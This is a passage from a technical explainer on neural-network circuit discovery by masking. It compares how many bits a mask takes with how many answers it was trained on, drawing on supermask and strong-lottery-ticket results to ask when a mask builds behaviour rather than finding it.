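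The resulting circuit keeps 34 heads, six of the 12 perceptrons and about a quarter of all hidden neurons, and it is right 95.8% of the time. In the same comparison, an Edge Pruning circuit was right 95.2% of the time but kept at least part of every perceptron, so Haider and colleagues describe their circuits as more compact.

The bit count gives a different ranking. The multi-granular mask takes about 24,000 bits, even if the sender skips every unit inside a switched-off block or head, while the Edge Pruning mask takes about 9,600. The multi-granular circuit's predictions were also further from the full model's, with a divergence of 0.47. A circuit with fewer parts can therefore take more bits to specify.

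Another option is to mask features learned by a second network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses four autoencoders, spaced about ten layers apart in the residual stream of one of Google's Gemma models. The mask has a separate entry for each feature at each token position and replaces deleted features with their average at that position. One circuit recovered 95% of the model's score difference between the right and wrong answers with fewer than 20 features.

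Specifying twenty features may still take hundreds of bits. If there were four autoencoders with 16,384 features each and the prompt had 20 tokens, the mask would have about 1.3 million entries, and picking 20 of them would take about 345 bits.

A feature mask acts as a filter at four depths. It restricts what later layers can read, but it leaves the weights between the filters unchanged. The averages also supply some information. In a task about Python code, for example, they indicate that the text is Python, so the mask doesn't have to keep features for that.

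The count can also miss information because the autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly. Some earlier methods add the missing part back through an "error node", which the circuit treats as one unit. The worse the autoencoder, the more information passes through this unit, and the shorter the mask becomes. The Gemma experiment leaves error nodes out, so everything that passes a filter goes through either a feature the mask keeps or an average.

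### Finer units and construction

The main argument for masking fine units is that a mechanism may not follow the boundaries of heads and perceptrons. Haider and colleagues cite evidence that one head often serves several unrelated functions, which a head mask can only keep or remove together, and that individual neurons can carry specific features.

The results on the name task fit this. In Yu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the component mask kept 83.9% of the components, while the edge mask reached full accuracy with 19% of them. But the result would look the same if edge masks just allow more ways to assemble a solution. To tell these explanations apart, we need either a case where the right answer is known or a prediction about the intact network.

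*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* includes two cases of the first kind. Tracr, a tool that turns a program into a transformer, produced one network that reverses a list and another that tracks the proportion of x's in a sequence. Edge Pruning recovered the known circuit exactly in both. These networks have only two or three layers and little besides the program, so they have far fewer parts that could form an alternative solution than a language model does.

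In the Gemma experiment, the circuit for looking up a name in a Python dictionary relied on features that detect repeated tokens. This suggested that the intact model would wrongly find a key if the name appeared in the dictionary only as a value. On such a prompt, the model gave 66% probability to the digit 1, as if the lookup had succeeded, and 8% to the start of the correct error message. The post shows one example, but the successful prediction is good evidence of discovery because it concerns the unmasked model on a kind of prompt that the mask had not been trained on.

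Weight masks fit their training questions only slightly better than edge masks in experiments by Yu and colleagues, and did about as well on new questions. The argument against fine units is that they give training more ways to build something new, which could make weight masks fit their discovery data much more closely than edge masks but do worse on new examples. Yu and colleagues trained both types of mask on 12 kinds of fact, such as capital cities and native languages, using only questions that GPT-2 Small answers correctly. Averaged over the 12 kinds, accuracy fell from 90.5% on the training questions to 72.3% on test questions for edge masks, and from 91.9% to 72.7% for weight masks.

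Weight masks had thousands of times more entries, but their drop was only about one percentage point larger, so the extra capacity led to little extra memorisation here. Both drops are large, which Yu and colleagues explain by suggesting that individual facts are stored in different places, so a mask that keeps some of them can lose others. Cao and colleagues also varied the granularity of subnetwork probing, using nine levels.

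Generalising to new examples does not rule out construction, though, as the speech models in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* show. One task was to recognise which of 15 vowels a speaker pronounced. An output layer trained on the intact Wav2Vec 2.0 encoder got 55.3% of test recordings right. After a weight mask deleted all but 3.1% of the encoder's weights, accuracy was 88.4%. Adding an edge mask that kept 0.6% of the edges lowered accuracy to 85.6%, although the edge mask helped on some other tasks.

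Restricting the available edges made little difference in this case. In one variant, heads could read only from the current and previous layers. By the paper's formula, this reduces the mask for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads from 32,491 edge entries to 12,403. Accuracy on vowels was 90.0% with this restriction. For consonants in HuBERT, another speech encoder, the same restriction lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 71.3%.

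The weight masks evidently contributed a lot. In another run, the output layer kept its random initial weights and only the masks were trained, and accuracy was still 85.3%. The paper concludes that the encoder's activations already contain the relevant computation. But a random output layer doesn't link its 15 outputs to the 15 vowels, so training the masks must have created that link. Specifying which output stands for which vowel takes only about 40 bits, a tiny fraction of the bits in a mask over millions of weights.

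When the encoder's weights were also random, the trained masks reached 74.3% on the vowels, compared with the 85.6% they reached on the pretrained encoder, so the masks used some of what pretraining had stored. The 74.3% is still 19 percentage points above the result for the intact pretrained encoder with a trained output layer.

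## What a mask can build from random weights

An untrained network has random weights, so it contains no learned mechanism for a mask to uncover. If a mask alone makes such a network accurate, the mask must have constructed the behaviour. Researchers first saw this in image classifiers, and the random speech encoder is another example.

### Supermasks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across the effect in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), while studying why some networks still work after losing most of their weights. They trained a small classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and made a mask that kept the weights that were largest after training. Applying this mask to the network's initial random weights raised accuracy from about 10%, which is chance, to nearly 40%. A mask that favoured large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised it to about 80%.

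Only the mask passed from the trained network to the untrained one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the mask works because training was already pushing many of the deleted weights towards zero, so deleting them does part of what training would have done. They call masks that work on untrained networks supermasks.

They then trained masks directly, using gradient descent to adjust each weight's probability of staying on. In one version, they also gave all the weights in a layer the same magnitude and kept their original signs, so the frozen network supplied only a random sign for each weight. The table shows the accuracy of this version on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories.

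| Network | Weights | Mask | Mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 266,000 | 96.4% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 4.3 million | 66.3% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 2.4 million | 66.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 65.4% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Rescaling multiplies the kept weights in a layer by the layer's total number of weights divided by the number kept. This adds nothing to the mask's description length, because the receiver can compute the factor from the mask. Rescaling compensates for the change in the size of a layer's output when weights are deleted, and it raised accuracy by 11 percentage points in the deepest network. Depending on the settings, the trained masks removed between 7% and 89% of the weights.

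In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) moved on to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Their method, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and keeps the highest-scoring share of weights in each layer. It keeps updating the scores of weights outside the mask, so they can return if they would help. The weights themselves stay random in every layer, including the first and last.

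A Wide ResNet-50 image classifier with 69 million random weights reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet when edge-popup kept 30% of them. A trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the mask kept, has the same accuracy. Training the whole Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%. The mask takes about 61 million bits under the code by count, and these bits hold everything the masked network learned.

Two other results show how much the choice of weights contributes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is greatest at 50%. When they made the random network wider but the mask still kept the same number of weights, accuracy rose because there were more weights to choose from.

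Masks can also turn random weights into a translation model. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) made each layer of the model by applying a different mask to the same layer of random weights. With frozen pretrained token embeddings, the model scored 34.14 on one dataset and 25.24 on another in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. These scores were 98% of a small trained transformer's on the first dataset and 92% of a larger one's on the second. With random embeddings, it scored 29.45 and 17.29.

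### The strong lottery ticket theorems

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that any sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without training. Such a subnetwork is now known as a strong lottery ticket. (An ordinary lottery ticket is a subnetwork that performs well after training.)

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of the conjecture for fully connected networks. For any target network with $l$ layers and suitably bounded weights, a random network with $2l$ layers and enough width has, with high probability, a weight mask that brings its output within $\epsilon$ of the target's on every input of norm at most 1. The required width is polynomial in the size of the target and in $1/\epsilon$.

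For a target with 10 layers of 100 neurons and an error of 0.01, Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) calculate in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* that the bound requires up to $2 \times 10^{15}$ random neurons per target weight. Their own theorem requires at most 630. They draw the random weights from a distribution that favours values near zero. Their proof also works without Malach and colleagues' limit on how much each layer can amplify its input, but the figure then rises to 2,450.

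Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, obtained a logarithmic bound for ordinary uniform random weights. If every layer of the target has width $d$, the random network needs twice as many layers, and its added layers need width

$$C\,d\,\log\frac{d^2\,l}{\min\{\epsilon,\delta\}}$$

where $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The theorem assumes that no target layer can make its input longer, that inputs have length at most 1, and that the random weights are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The target uses ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a single random network contains a mask for every such target.

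### How subsets of random numbers reach a target

The mask has to produce a chosen weight $w$ from random numbers that it can't alter. One method is to draw many numbers and keep the one closest to $w$, but getting within $\epsilon$ takes roughly $1/\epsilon$ draws. Pensia and colleagues instead keep several numbers and use their sum.

Suppose the frozen numbers are 0.83, 0.42, 0.14, −0.06, −0.27 and −0.58.

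| Target | Closest single number | Numbers kept | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42, 0.14, −0.27 | 0.29 |
| −0.45 | −0.58 | 0.14, −0.58 | −0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.83, −0.06, −0.27 | 0.50 |

The six numbers have 64 subsets, and for every target between −0.5 and 0.5, at least one subset sums to within 0.04 of the target. The closest single number can be more than 0.15 from the target. Keeping 0.42, 0.14 and −0.06 also gives 0.50, so different masks can produce the same weight.

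To see how this improves with more numbers, say that a set of numbers covers a target if one of its subsets sums to within $\epsilon$ of it. Let $p$ be the fraction of the range from −0.5 to 0.5 that the set covers. Before any draws, the only sum is zero, which covers everything from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so $p$ starts at $2\epsilon$.

Now draw another number $X$, uniform between −1 and 1. An uncovered target $z$ becomes covered if $z - X$ was already covered, because adding $X$ to the subset for $z - X$ gives a sum near $z$. The covered targets have total length $p$ and all lie within 1 of $z$. Since $X$ is uniform over a range of length 2, it lands on a suitable value with probability $p/2$. The expected coverage after the draw is therefore at least

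$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{p}{2}$$

On average, each draw multiplies $p$ by almost 1.5 while $p$ is small, and covers at least a quarter of what remains uncovered once $p$ passes one half. Both stages take a number of draws proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

For $\epsilon = 0.01$, coverage starts at 2%. If it grew by exactly the expected amount each time, it would pass 99% after 17 draws. Any target still uncovered would be within 0.01 of a covered one, and so within 0.02 of a subset sum. Actual draws can add less coverage than expected, but the rigorous proof, which Pensia and colleagues take from a 1998 paper by George Lueker, shows that the number of draws needed still grows only logarithmically.

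Far fewer draws would not be enough. A set of $n$ numbers has $2^n$ subsets, each covering a stretch of length at most $2\epsilon$, so covering a range of length 1 takes at least $\log_2(1/(2\epsilon))$ numbers. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this means at least six numbers.

Orseau and colleagues' proof also shows how to find a subset. Suppose the target is between 0 and 1, and there is one random number $v_i$ between $(2/3)^{i+1}$ and $(2/3)^i$ for each $i$ from 1 to $k$. Go through the numbers from largest to smallest and subtract $v_i$ from what remains of the target whenever the remainder is above $(2/3)^i$. If the remainder was at most $(2/3)^{i-1}$ before the subtraction, afterwards it is at most

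$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{i-1} - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{i+1} = \tfrac{5}{6}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{i}$$

After step $i$ the remainder is at most $(2/3)^i$, whether or not that step subtracts a number. Twelve steps bring it below 0.01. The numbers are drawn from a distribution that makes each of the twelve intervals equally likely, and 88 draws are enough to put a number in every interval with 99% probability.

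### From one weight to a network

To build a whole network, the proofs use two random layers for each layer of the target. A path through a hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$ contributes $ba\,x$ when $a$ and the input $x$ are both positive. The products $ba$ serve as the random numbers, and the mask keeps a subset whose sum is close to the target weight $w$. Paths with negative $a$ do the same for negative inputs. Pensia and colleagues reuse the first random layer for all the neurons in the next one, which reduces the width needed.

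One experiment tested the subset-sum step on a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights. For each weight, an optimisation program searched about 21 newly drawn random numbers for the subset whose sum was closest to that weight. The rebuilt network kept the original accuracy of 97.19%. The computation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and needed the trained network as a target, whereas edge-popup and similar methods use only the task's examples.

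At 21 entries per weight, the mask in this experiment has about 8.3 million entries, all of which encode the values of the trained weights. Any code requires about 6.6 bits to specify a weight between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. Pensia and colleagues use a similar counting argument to prove that their theorem is close to optimal. A $d \times d$ weight matrix has $d^2$ weights, so distinguishing all such matrices to precision $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ bits, and the random network requires at least that many weights to mask.

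This gives a practical check on claims that a mask has constructed something. The mask over edges for the name task in GPT-2 Small takes about 6,300 bits, which is enough to specify fewer than 1,000 arbitrary weights to within 0.01. A mask this short can build something complicated only from parts that training has already made useful.

### Attention and transformers

In a fully connected network, extra layers supply the sums that the proof needs, but an attention head already contains suitable sums. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) point out that a head's attention pattern depends on its query and key matrices only through their product. Each entry of that product is a sum over the head's hidden dimension, so a mask can adjust the entry by choosing which terms to keep. The value and output matrices also appear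 only as a product. A masked random attention layer can therefore approximate a trained one without extra layers.

The theorem has several conditions. Each of the target's matrices must be unable to lengthen its input. The random value and output weights must be uniform between −1 and 1, while the query and key weights need a range wider by a factor of $n_K^{1/4}$, where $n_K$ is the hidden dimension used for queries and keys. For $H$ heads, input dimension $d$ and inputs whose size is bounded by $\alpha$, that dimension has to satisfy

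$$n_K \ge C\,d\,\log\frac{8H\alpha^3 d^{3/2}}{\epsilon}$$

and the value dimension has to satisfy a similar condition. The length of the text doesn't appear, so the same mask works for long and short inputs.

A head in GPT-2 Small has an input dimension of 768 and a hidden dimension of 64. If a random head and its target are both that size, the mask has one entry for each target weight. One bit per weight is too little to reproduce an arbitrary head accurately, so the theorem requires random heads much larger than their targets.

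Otsuka and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers, but only those without normalization layers, which models such as GPT-2 use to rescale the residual stream. The required width grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. In a test on a small synthetic task, the error of a masked attention layer halved with about every 12 dimensions added to the random head, consistent with the exponential decrease the theorem predicts.

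They also used edge-popup to train masks on Wikipedia text for random GPT-2 models of three sizes, which do have normalization layers. Making the query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, as the theory suggests, improved the masked models' predictions, bringing them closer to those of trained models. The theorem doesn't explain this success, but the experiment shows that trained masks can build some language ability in random transformers with an ordinary design.

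In practice, weights also have limited numerical precision. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) adapts the subset-sum step to random weights limited to a fixed set of evenly spaced values. The number of random weights needed still grows only logarithmically with the number of available values.

### Storing arbitrary labels

We can also measure what a mask can build by counting how many random binary labels it can fit. By the same counting as for the toy unit, the $2^N$ masks over $N$ units can fit at most $2^N$ of the $2^P$ ways to label $P$ inputs. A binary mask can therefore store at most about one arbitrary label per entry, regardless of the frozen network.

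A single unit falls somewhat short of this limit. The unit takes a weighted sum of fixed random inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If each weight can be +1 or −1, the usual estimate from statistical physics is that the unit can fit about 0.83 random labels per weight, or about 830 labels for 1,000 weights. The estimate is lower if each weight can be 0 or 1. A mask over frozen weights of equal size and random sign falls under the 0-or-1 case, because a frozen weight's sign only flips the sign of an input that is already random.

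One reason for the lower capacity is that masks resemble each other. Two random lists of +1s and −1s are usually close to perpendicular, so their outputs differ on about half of all inputs. Two masks that each keep a random half of the weights share about half of their kept weights, so the angle between them is about 60 degrees and their outputs differ on only about a third of inputs.

These figures describe what the best possible choice of weights could store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much gradient descent stores in practice. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for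 each parameter increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

An adapter is closer to a mask, since it also changes the behaviour of a frozen network. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the same method to LoRA adapters, which add small trainable matrices to a frozen model's weight matrices, in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the model's weights were trained. Adapters on perceptrons stored about 50% more than adapters of similar size on attention layers, so capacity depends on more than the number of trainable parameters.

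They also compared a pretrained frozen model with a random one. At first, an adapter on the random model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained model, because the random model's outputs were too small to express confident predictions. When a single trainable number was added to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. Pretraining therefore did not increase the adapter's capacity for arbitrary data. The result fits the supermask experiments, where correcting the scale of a random network made a large difference.

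By these measures, masks can store much less than ordinary training. A mask over the weights in GPT-2 Small's layers can store at most 85 million arbitrary bits, while training the same weights could store about 306 million, at 3.6 bits per weight. The limit is lower for sparse masks. The 6,300-bit edge mask can store no more than a LoRA adapter with roughly 2,000 to 3,000 trainable parameters, and the 11.4-million-bit weight mask for the same task can store no more than an adapter with 3 to 6 million. The mask figures are upper limits and the adapter figures are measurements, so masks may store even less than this comparison suggests.

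### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that suitable masks exist, but not that gradient descent can find them. Malach and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can always find the best weight mask, because it could also find the best two-layer network for any data, which is a hard problem. This is a worst-case result, however, and in the image experiments gradient descent does find good masks for some real tasks.

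But finding good masks is still unreliable. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in *Double-Scoring* on a random network with three hidden layers, using 5,000 training images of clothing from ten categories. Edge-popup reached 77.7% accuracy when it removed 90% of the weights, but only 60.6% when it removed 95%. The researchers argue that edge-popup's main weakness is that someone has to choose in advance how many weights to keep in each layer. Even a network with 950 weights in three layers allows more than 18 million such choices.

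One alternative to edge-popup gives each weight a second, dummy score and keeps a fixed share of the combined list of real and dummy scores. The number of real weights kept in each layer can therefore change during training. At one setting, the method removed 81% of the weights and reached 82.7% accuracy. At a sparser setting, it removed 90% and reached 78.0%, almost the same as edge-popup at that density. In this test, the method's advantage came mostly from keeping more weights than requested.

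The theorems also depend on masking individual weights. Malach and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer random network, masking whole neurons is about as powerful as leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the output weights. Such a model needs exponentially many random neurons in the number of inputs to approximate even one chosen ReLU neuron, unless its output weights are extremely large. Masking individual weights can approximate the same neuron with a random network of polynomial size, because it can change what each hidden neuron responds to.

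Later work confirms that the size of the units matters. The full title of *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) refers to an exponential gap between removing whole structures and removing single weights. Coarser masks still have some power, and *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) proves a positive result for image networks. But none of the theorems described here covers masks over the heads or edges of a transformer, the units that circuit researchers most often use.

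Finally, the theorems assume independent random weights, and a trained network's weights are neither. This could make construction harder, because a trained network may lack the variety of values that subset sums need, or easier, because a mask can combine parts that already do something useful. The circuit that output "is" after male names and "when" after female ones needed only about 30 units, far too few to build a language model's behaviour from random weights.

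The masks also differ in density. Supermasks on CIFAR-10 worked best when they kept around half of the weights, while the edge and weight masks for the name task kept only 2% to 3%. The results on random networks therefore show that long masks over single weights can create a behaviour the network didn't have, but not how often short masks on a trained model do the same. They are still a reason to repeat a circuit search on an untrained network as a control.

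## Comparing a mask's bits with its discovery data

A mask can memorise its discovery data only if it holds at least as many bits as the answers in that data. A researcher can check this by counting the bits in each.

### Bits in the answers

If each of $n$ examples has one right answer out of $K$, the answers hold at most $n\log_2 K$ bits. A choice between two names supplies one bit, and a choice among four sentences supplies two. Each example supplies less when some answers are right more often than others, such as about 0.47 bits if one of two answers is right 90% of the time.

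The count should include only examples that the search used. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each search with Conmy and colleagues' ACDC method sampled 256 examples, but the software read only one batch. For the largest of the five models, with 1.4 billion parameters, that batch held 64 examples. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) trained an edge mask for the name task on 200 examples. The answers for a two-way task therefore often hold only a few hundred bits.

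A single label can occasionally reveal more than this. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner choosing among many possible rules. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally plausible and only one of them predicts the answer in the example. Seeing that answer gives the learner ten bits of information about the rule, even if the question was yes or no. But such an answer is rare, because the other 1,023 rules predict the opposite. Averaged over the possible answers, a label can't reveal more than $\log_2 K$ bits about the rule, and the measure that Donoway and colleagues define assigns it no more than that.

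The count changes when the mask is trained to match the intact network's full output, as in Edge Pruning. GPT-2 Small assigns a probability to each of 50,257 tokens. Naming its top token can take up to 15.6 bits, and the full list of probabilities contains far more, so one bit per prompt understates the information available in training. However, the frozen network and the prompts fully determine these targets, and a mask that keeps every unit matches them exactly. For masks trained this way, the count of right answers still helps to judge whether the mask could have memorised them, but it doesn't limit how much information the training signal supplied.

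### The chance of fitting random labels

Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of $n$ examples, each with two possible answers. A mask chosen in advance matches all of them with probability $2^{-n}$. There are $2^N$ masks over $N$ units, and the chance that at least one of them matches is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{some mask fits all } n \text{ labels}) \le 2^N \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^{N-n}$$

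For the toy unit's three-entry mask and eight random labels, the bound is $2^{-5}$, or 8 in 256, which is close to the true chance of 7 in 256.

The chance that any mask over GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads fits 200 random labels is at most $2^{-56}$, or about 1 in 70 million billion. This bound holds for every training method because it covers every possible mask. If a head mask fits 200 real labels, the labels must have some structure that the frozen network can extract from the prompts. For a mask over the 85 million weights in the same layers, the bound is far above 1, so it doesn't rule out the mask memorising the labels.

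With $K$ possible answers and a code fixed in advance, the bound becomes $2^{L - n\log_2 K}$, where $L$ is the mask's code length. It covers every mask with a code of $L$ bits or fewer. If the answers contain ten more bits than the mask's code, the chance is below 1 in 1,000.

Real masks usually make some mistakes. If we allow up to $e$ errors, each mask fits more of the possible label lists, and for two answers the bound is

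$$2^{N-n}\sum_{i=0}^{e}\binom{n}{i}$$

For 144 heads and 200 labels, allowing five errors raises the bound to about 1 in 28 million, which is still negligible. Allowing ten raises it to about 1 in 3. This argument therefore rules out memorisation for a head mask that gets 97.5% of 200 answers right, but not for one that gets 95% right.

The two-part code leads to the same conclusion. Identifying up to five wrong answers takes about 31 bits, so the mask and its corrections take 175 bits, compared with 200 for the labels alone. In general, the probability of saving $s$ or more bits on random labels is at most $2^{-s}$. This bound also holds when the masked network gives probabilities instead of definite answers.

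### Accuracy on new examples

A similar argument limits how badly a short mask can do on new examples. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the standard proof. Take a mask that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. It gets $n$ independently drawn examples right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $2^L$ masks with codes of up to $L$ bits, so the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is at most $2^L e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ gives

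$$\varepsilon = \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every mask that fits all the examples and has a code of at most $L$ bits has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$.

If a 144-bit mask fits 2,500 examples perfectly, its error rate on new examples is at most about 4%, with 95% confidence. With 200 examples the bound is 51%, which is no better than guessing between two names. So a mask can be too short to memorise 200 random labels and still have no useful guarantee on new examples. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% takes about $20L\ln 2$ examples.

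*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that each hypothesis can have its own guarantee, depending on its description length. A mask that keeps few units therefore gets a better guarantee under the code by count than a mask from the same search that keeps half the units.

To allow for training errors, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses a bound by Blum and Langford based on splitting a pool of examples at random into a training half and a test half. If a fixed mask makes $b$ errors in the pool, the chance that they all land in the test half is roughly $2^{-b}$. Each additional error roughly halves that chance, but having more masks to choose from makes it more likely that at least one has all its errors in the test half. For a 144-bit mask with no errors on 2,500 training examples, the bound allows 145 errors on 2,500 test examples, or 5.8%,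 again with 95% confidence. If the mask gets 2% of the training examples wrong, the bound allows roughly 12% on the test examples.

Both bounds apply only to new examples from the same source. If a program fills 30 templates with random names, the guarantee covers other sentences from that program, but a mask could still fail on ordinary text.

### Masks for half of a rule

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used weight masks to test whether a network that learns a two-part rule computes the parts separately. Each example contains four items, three of which follow the rule, and the network must pick the one that doesn't. In one image task, the rule is that one shape lies inside another and touches it. In one language task, three sentences have a plural subject and a plural verb, and the fourth has a mismatch, as in "the officers that love the assistant is short".

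They first trained a network on the whole rule. For the language tasks, the network was BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT. It represents each sentence as a list of numbers and picks the sentence least similar to the others. They then froze the network and trained a mask on a task that depends on only one part of the rule, such as whether the subject is plural.

Two sets of test examples separate the parts. In the target set, the odd sentence breaks only the part that the mask learned, and in the other set it breaks only the remaining part. If the network computes the parts separately, the masked network should do better on the target set than on the other, and deleting the mask's weights from the full network should hurt performance more on the target set.

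The masked networks did better on the target set throughout. The deletions often had the expected effect, but some image networks seemed to compute only one of the two parts in a separate set of weights. Lepori and colleagues also ran the procedure on untrained networks as a control.

### Comparing published masks with their data

Lepori and colleagues report how many weights each mask keeps and how many examples they trained it on. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports the same information for masks over edges. The bit counts in the table below are calculated from those numbers using the code by count. The BERT-Small tasks have four possible answers per example, and the others have two.

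| Network and task | Units kept | Mask length | Bits in answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Small, plural subject | 69,748 of 12,845,056 weights | 625,000 | 19,000 | 33 |
| Pretrained BERT-Small, singular subject | 8,514 of 12,845,056 weights | 102,000 | 19,000 | 5.4 |
| Pretrained BERT-Small, plural pronoun | 11,251 of 12,845,056 weights | 130,500 | 5,000 | 26 |
| CodeLlama-13B, true or false, instructions | 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges | 13,900 | 3,840 | 3.6 |
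| CodeLlama-13B, true or false, solved examples in the prompt | 1,464 of 3,872,820 edges | 18,800 | 3,840 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 Small, names, 200 examples | about 1,105 of 32,491 edges | 7,000 | 200 | 35 |
| GPT-2 Small, names, about 96,000 examples | about 1,105 of 32,491 edges | 7,000 | 96,000 | 0.07 |

Only the last mask holds fewer bits than the answers in its training examples. If it had picked the right name in every training example, the counting bound would limit its error rate to about 5% on new examples from the same templates. For the other six masks, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the error rate.

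The 8,514-weight mask is the smallest that Lepori and colleagues report, and it still holds over five times as many bits as its answers. Their largest BERT-Small mask keeps 6.7 million weights and takes about 12.8 million bits, while its answers hold 5,000 bits.

Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of training settings for each network and part of the rule, and choosing among them adds less than five bits to a mask's total. But among the masks that reached 90% accuracy, they kept the one whose deletion most clearly hurt performance on the target part more than on the other part, as measured on validation examples. This difference is one of the effects the study set out to measure, so the selection could make the networks look more modular than they are in a way the bit count can't reveal.

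### When the mask is larger than its data

A mask that holds more bits than the answers in its discovery data has not necessarily memorised them. The bit count includes every choice the mask records, many of which may not affect the answers. Training may also be unable to find masks that fit arbitrary labels, even if they exist, and only a run on random labels can test whether it can.

Accuracy on held-out examples is a more direct check, and it works for masks of any length. Training has already fixed the mask, so the calculation doesn't have to allow for all the other possible masks. Suppose a mask gets 90% of 200 new four-way examples right. If it had only memorised its training answers and performed at chance on new examples, the probability of scoring this high would be less than 1 in $10^{80}$. The check is valid only if the held-out examples played no part in choosing the mask or its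 settings.

The two GPT-2 Small masks in the table show that the ratio can have little effect on test performance. With 200 training examples, the edge mask holds 35 times as many bits as the answers, and its divergence from the full model on test examples is 0.25. With 400 examples the divergence is 0.22. With about 96,000 it is 0.20, although the mask holds far fewer bits than the answers. If the first mask had mostly memorised its 200 prompts, the extra data should have reduced the divergence much more.

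Changing the prompt format also tests whether the CodeLlama-13B masks store memorised answers. The mask trained on prompts with instructions gets 74.5% of expressions right when the prompt contains solved examples instead, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The mask trained on solved examples gets 75.75% right with instructions, compared with 82% for the full model. Both masks lose some accuracy outside their own format, but memorised answers would not carry over this well.

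However, held-out accuracy doesn't show that the mask found a mechanism the intact network uses. In Ramanujan and colleagues' random image classifier, a 61-million-bit mask constructed the entire behaviour and still worked on held-out photographs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, so its labels hold at most 12.8 million bits. The mask therefore had more bits than the labels, but its held-out accuracy shows that it didn't just memorise them.

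Held-out examples from the same templates can also share a shortcut. In the sentences that Lepori and colleagues kept, the subject is always the second word. A mask can therefore get the subject's number from the second word without identifying the subject. They acknowledge this and say it doesn't affect their question, which is how the network organises the parts of a rule. It would matter for a claim that the mask shows how BERT-Small identifies subjects.

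A code with a prior can also bring a large mask's description length below the size of its discovery data. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) points out that such a prior can also improve the guarantee for new examples, regardless of the total number of hypotheses. For ordinary trained networks, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed large image classifiers with existing tools and used their compressed size to obtain the first useful guarantees for modern networks of this kind.

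For the 8,514-weight mask, the code would have to shrink from 102,000 bits to under 19,000, or from 12 bits per kept weight to about 2. A shortlist of about 19,000 of the 12.8 million weights could achieve this if it included every weight the mask keeps. The sender and receiver would have to agree on the shortlist without using the answers. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* makes a shortlist by scoring all edges, then trains its mask only on the promising ones. But the scores come from the task's own examples, so the shortlist is part of the search's result and its bits have to be counted.

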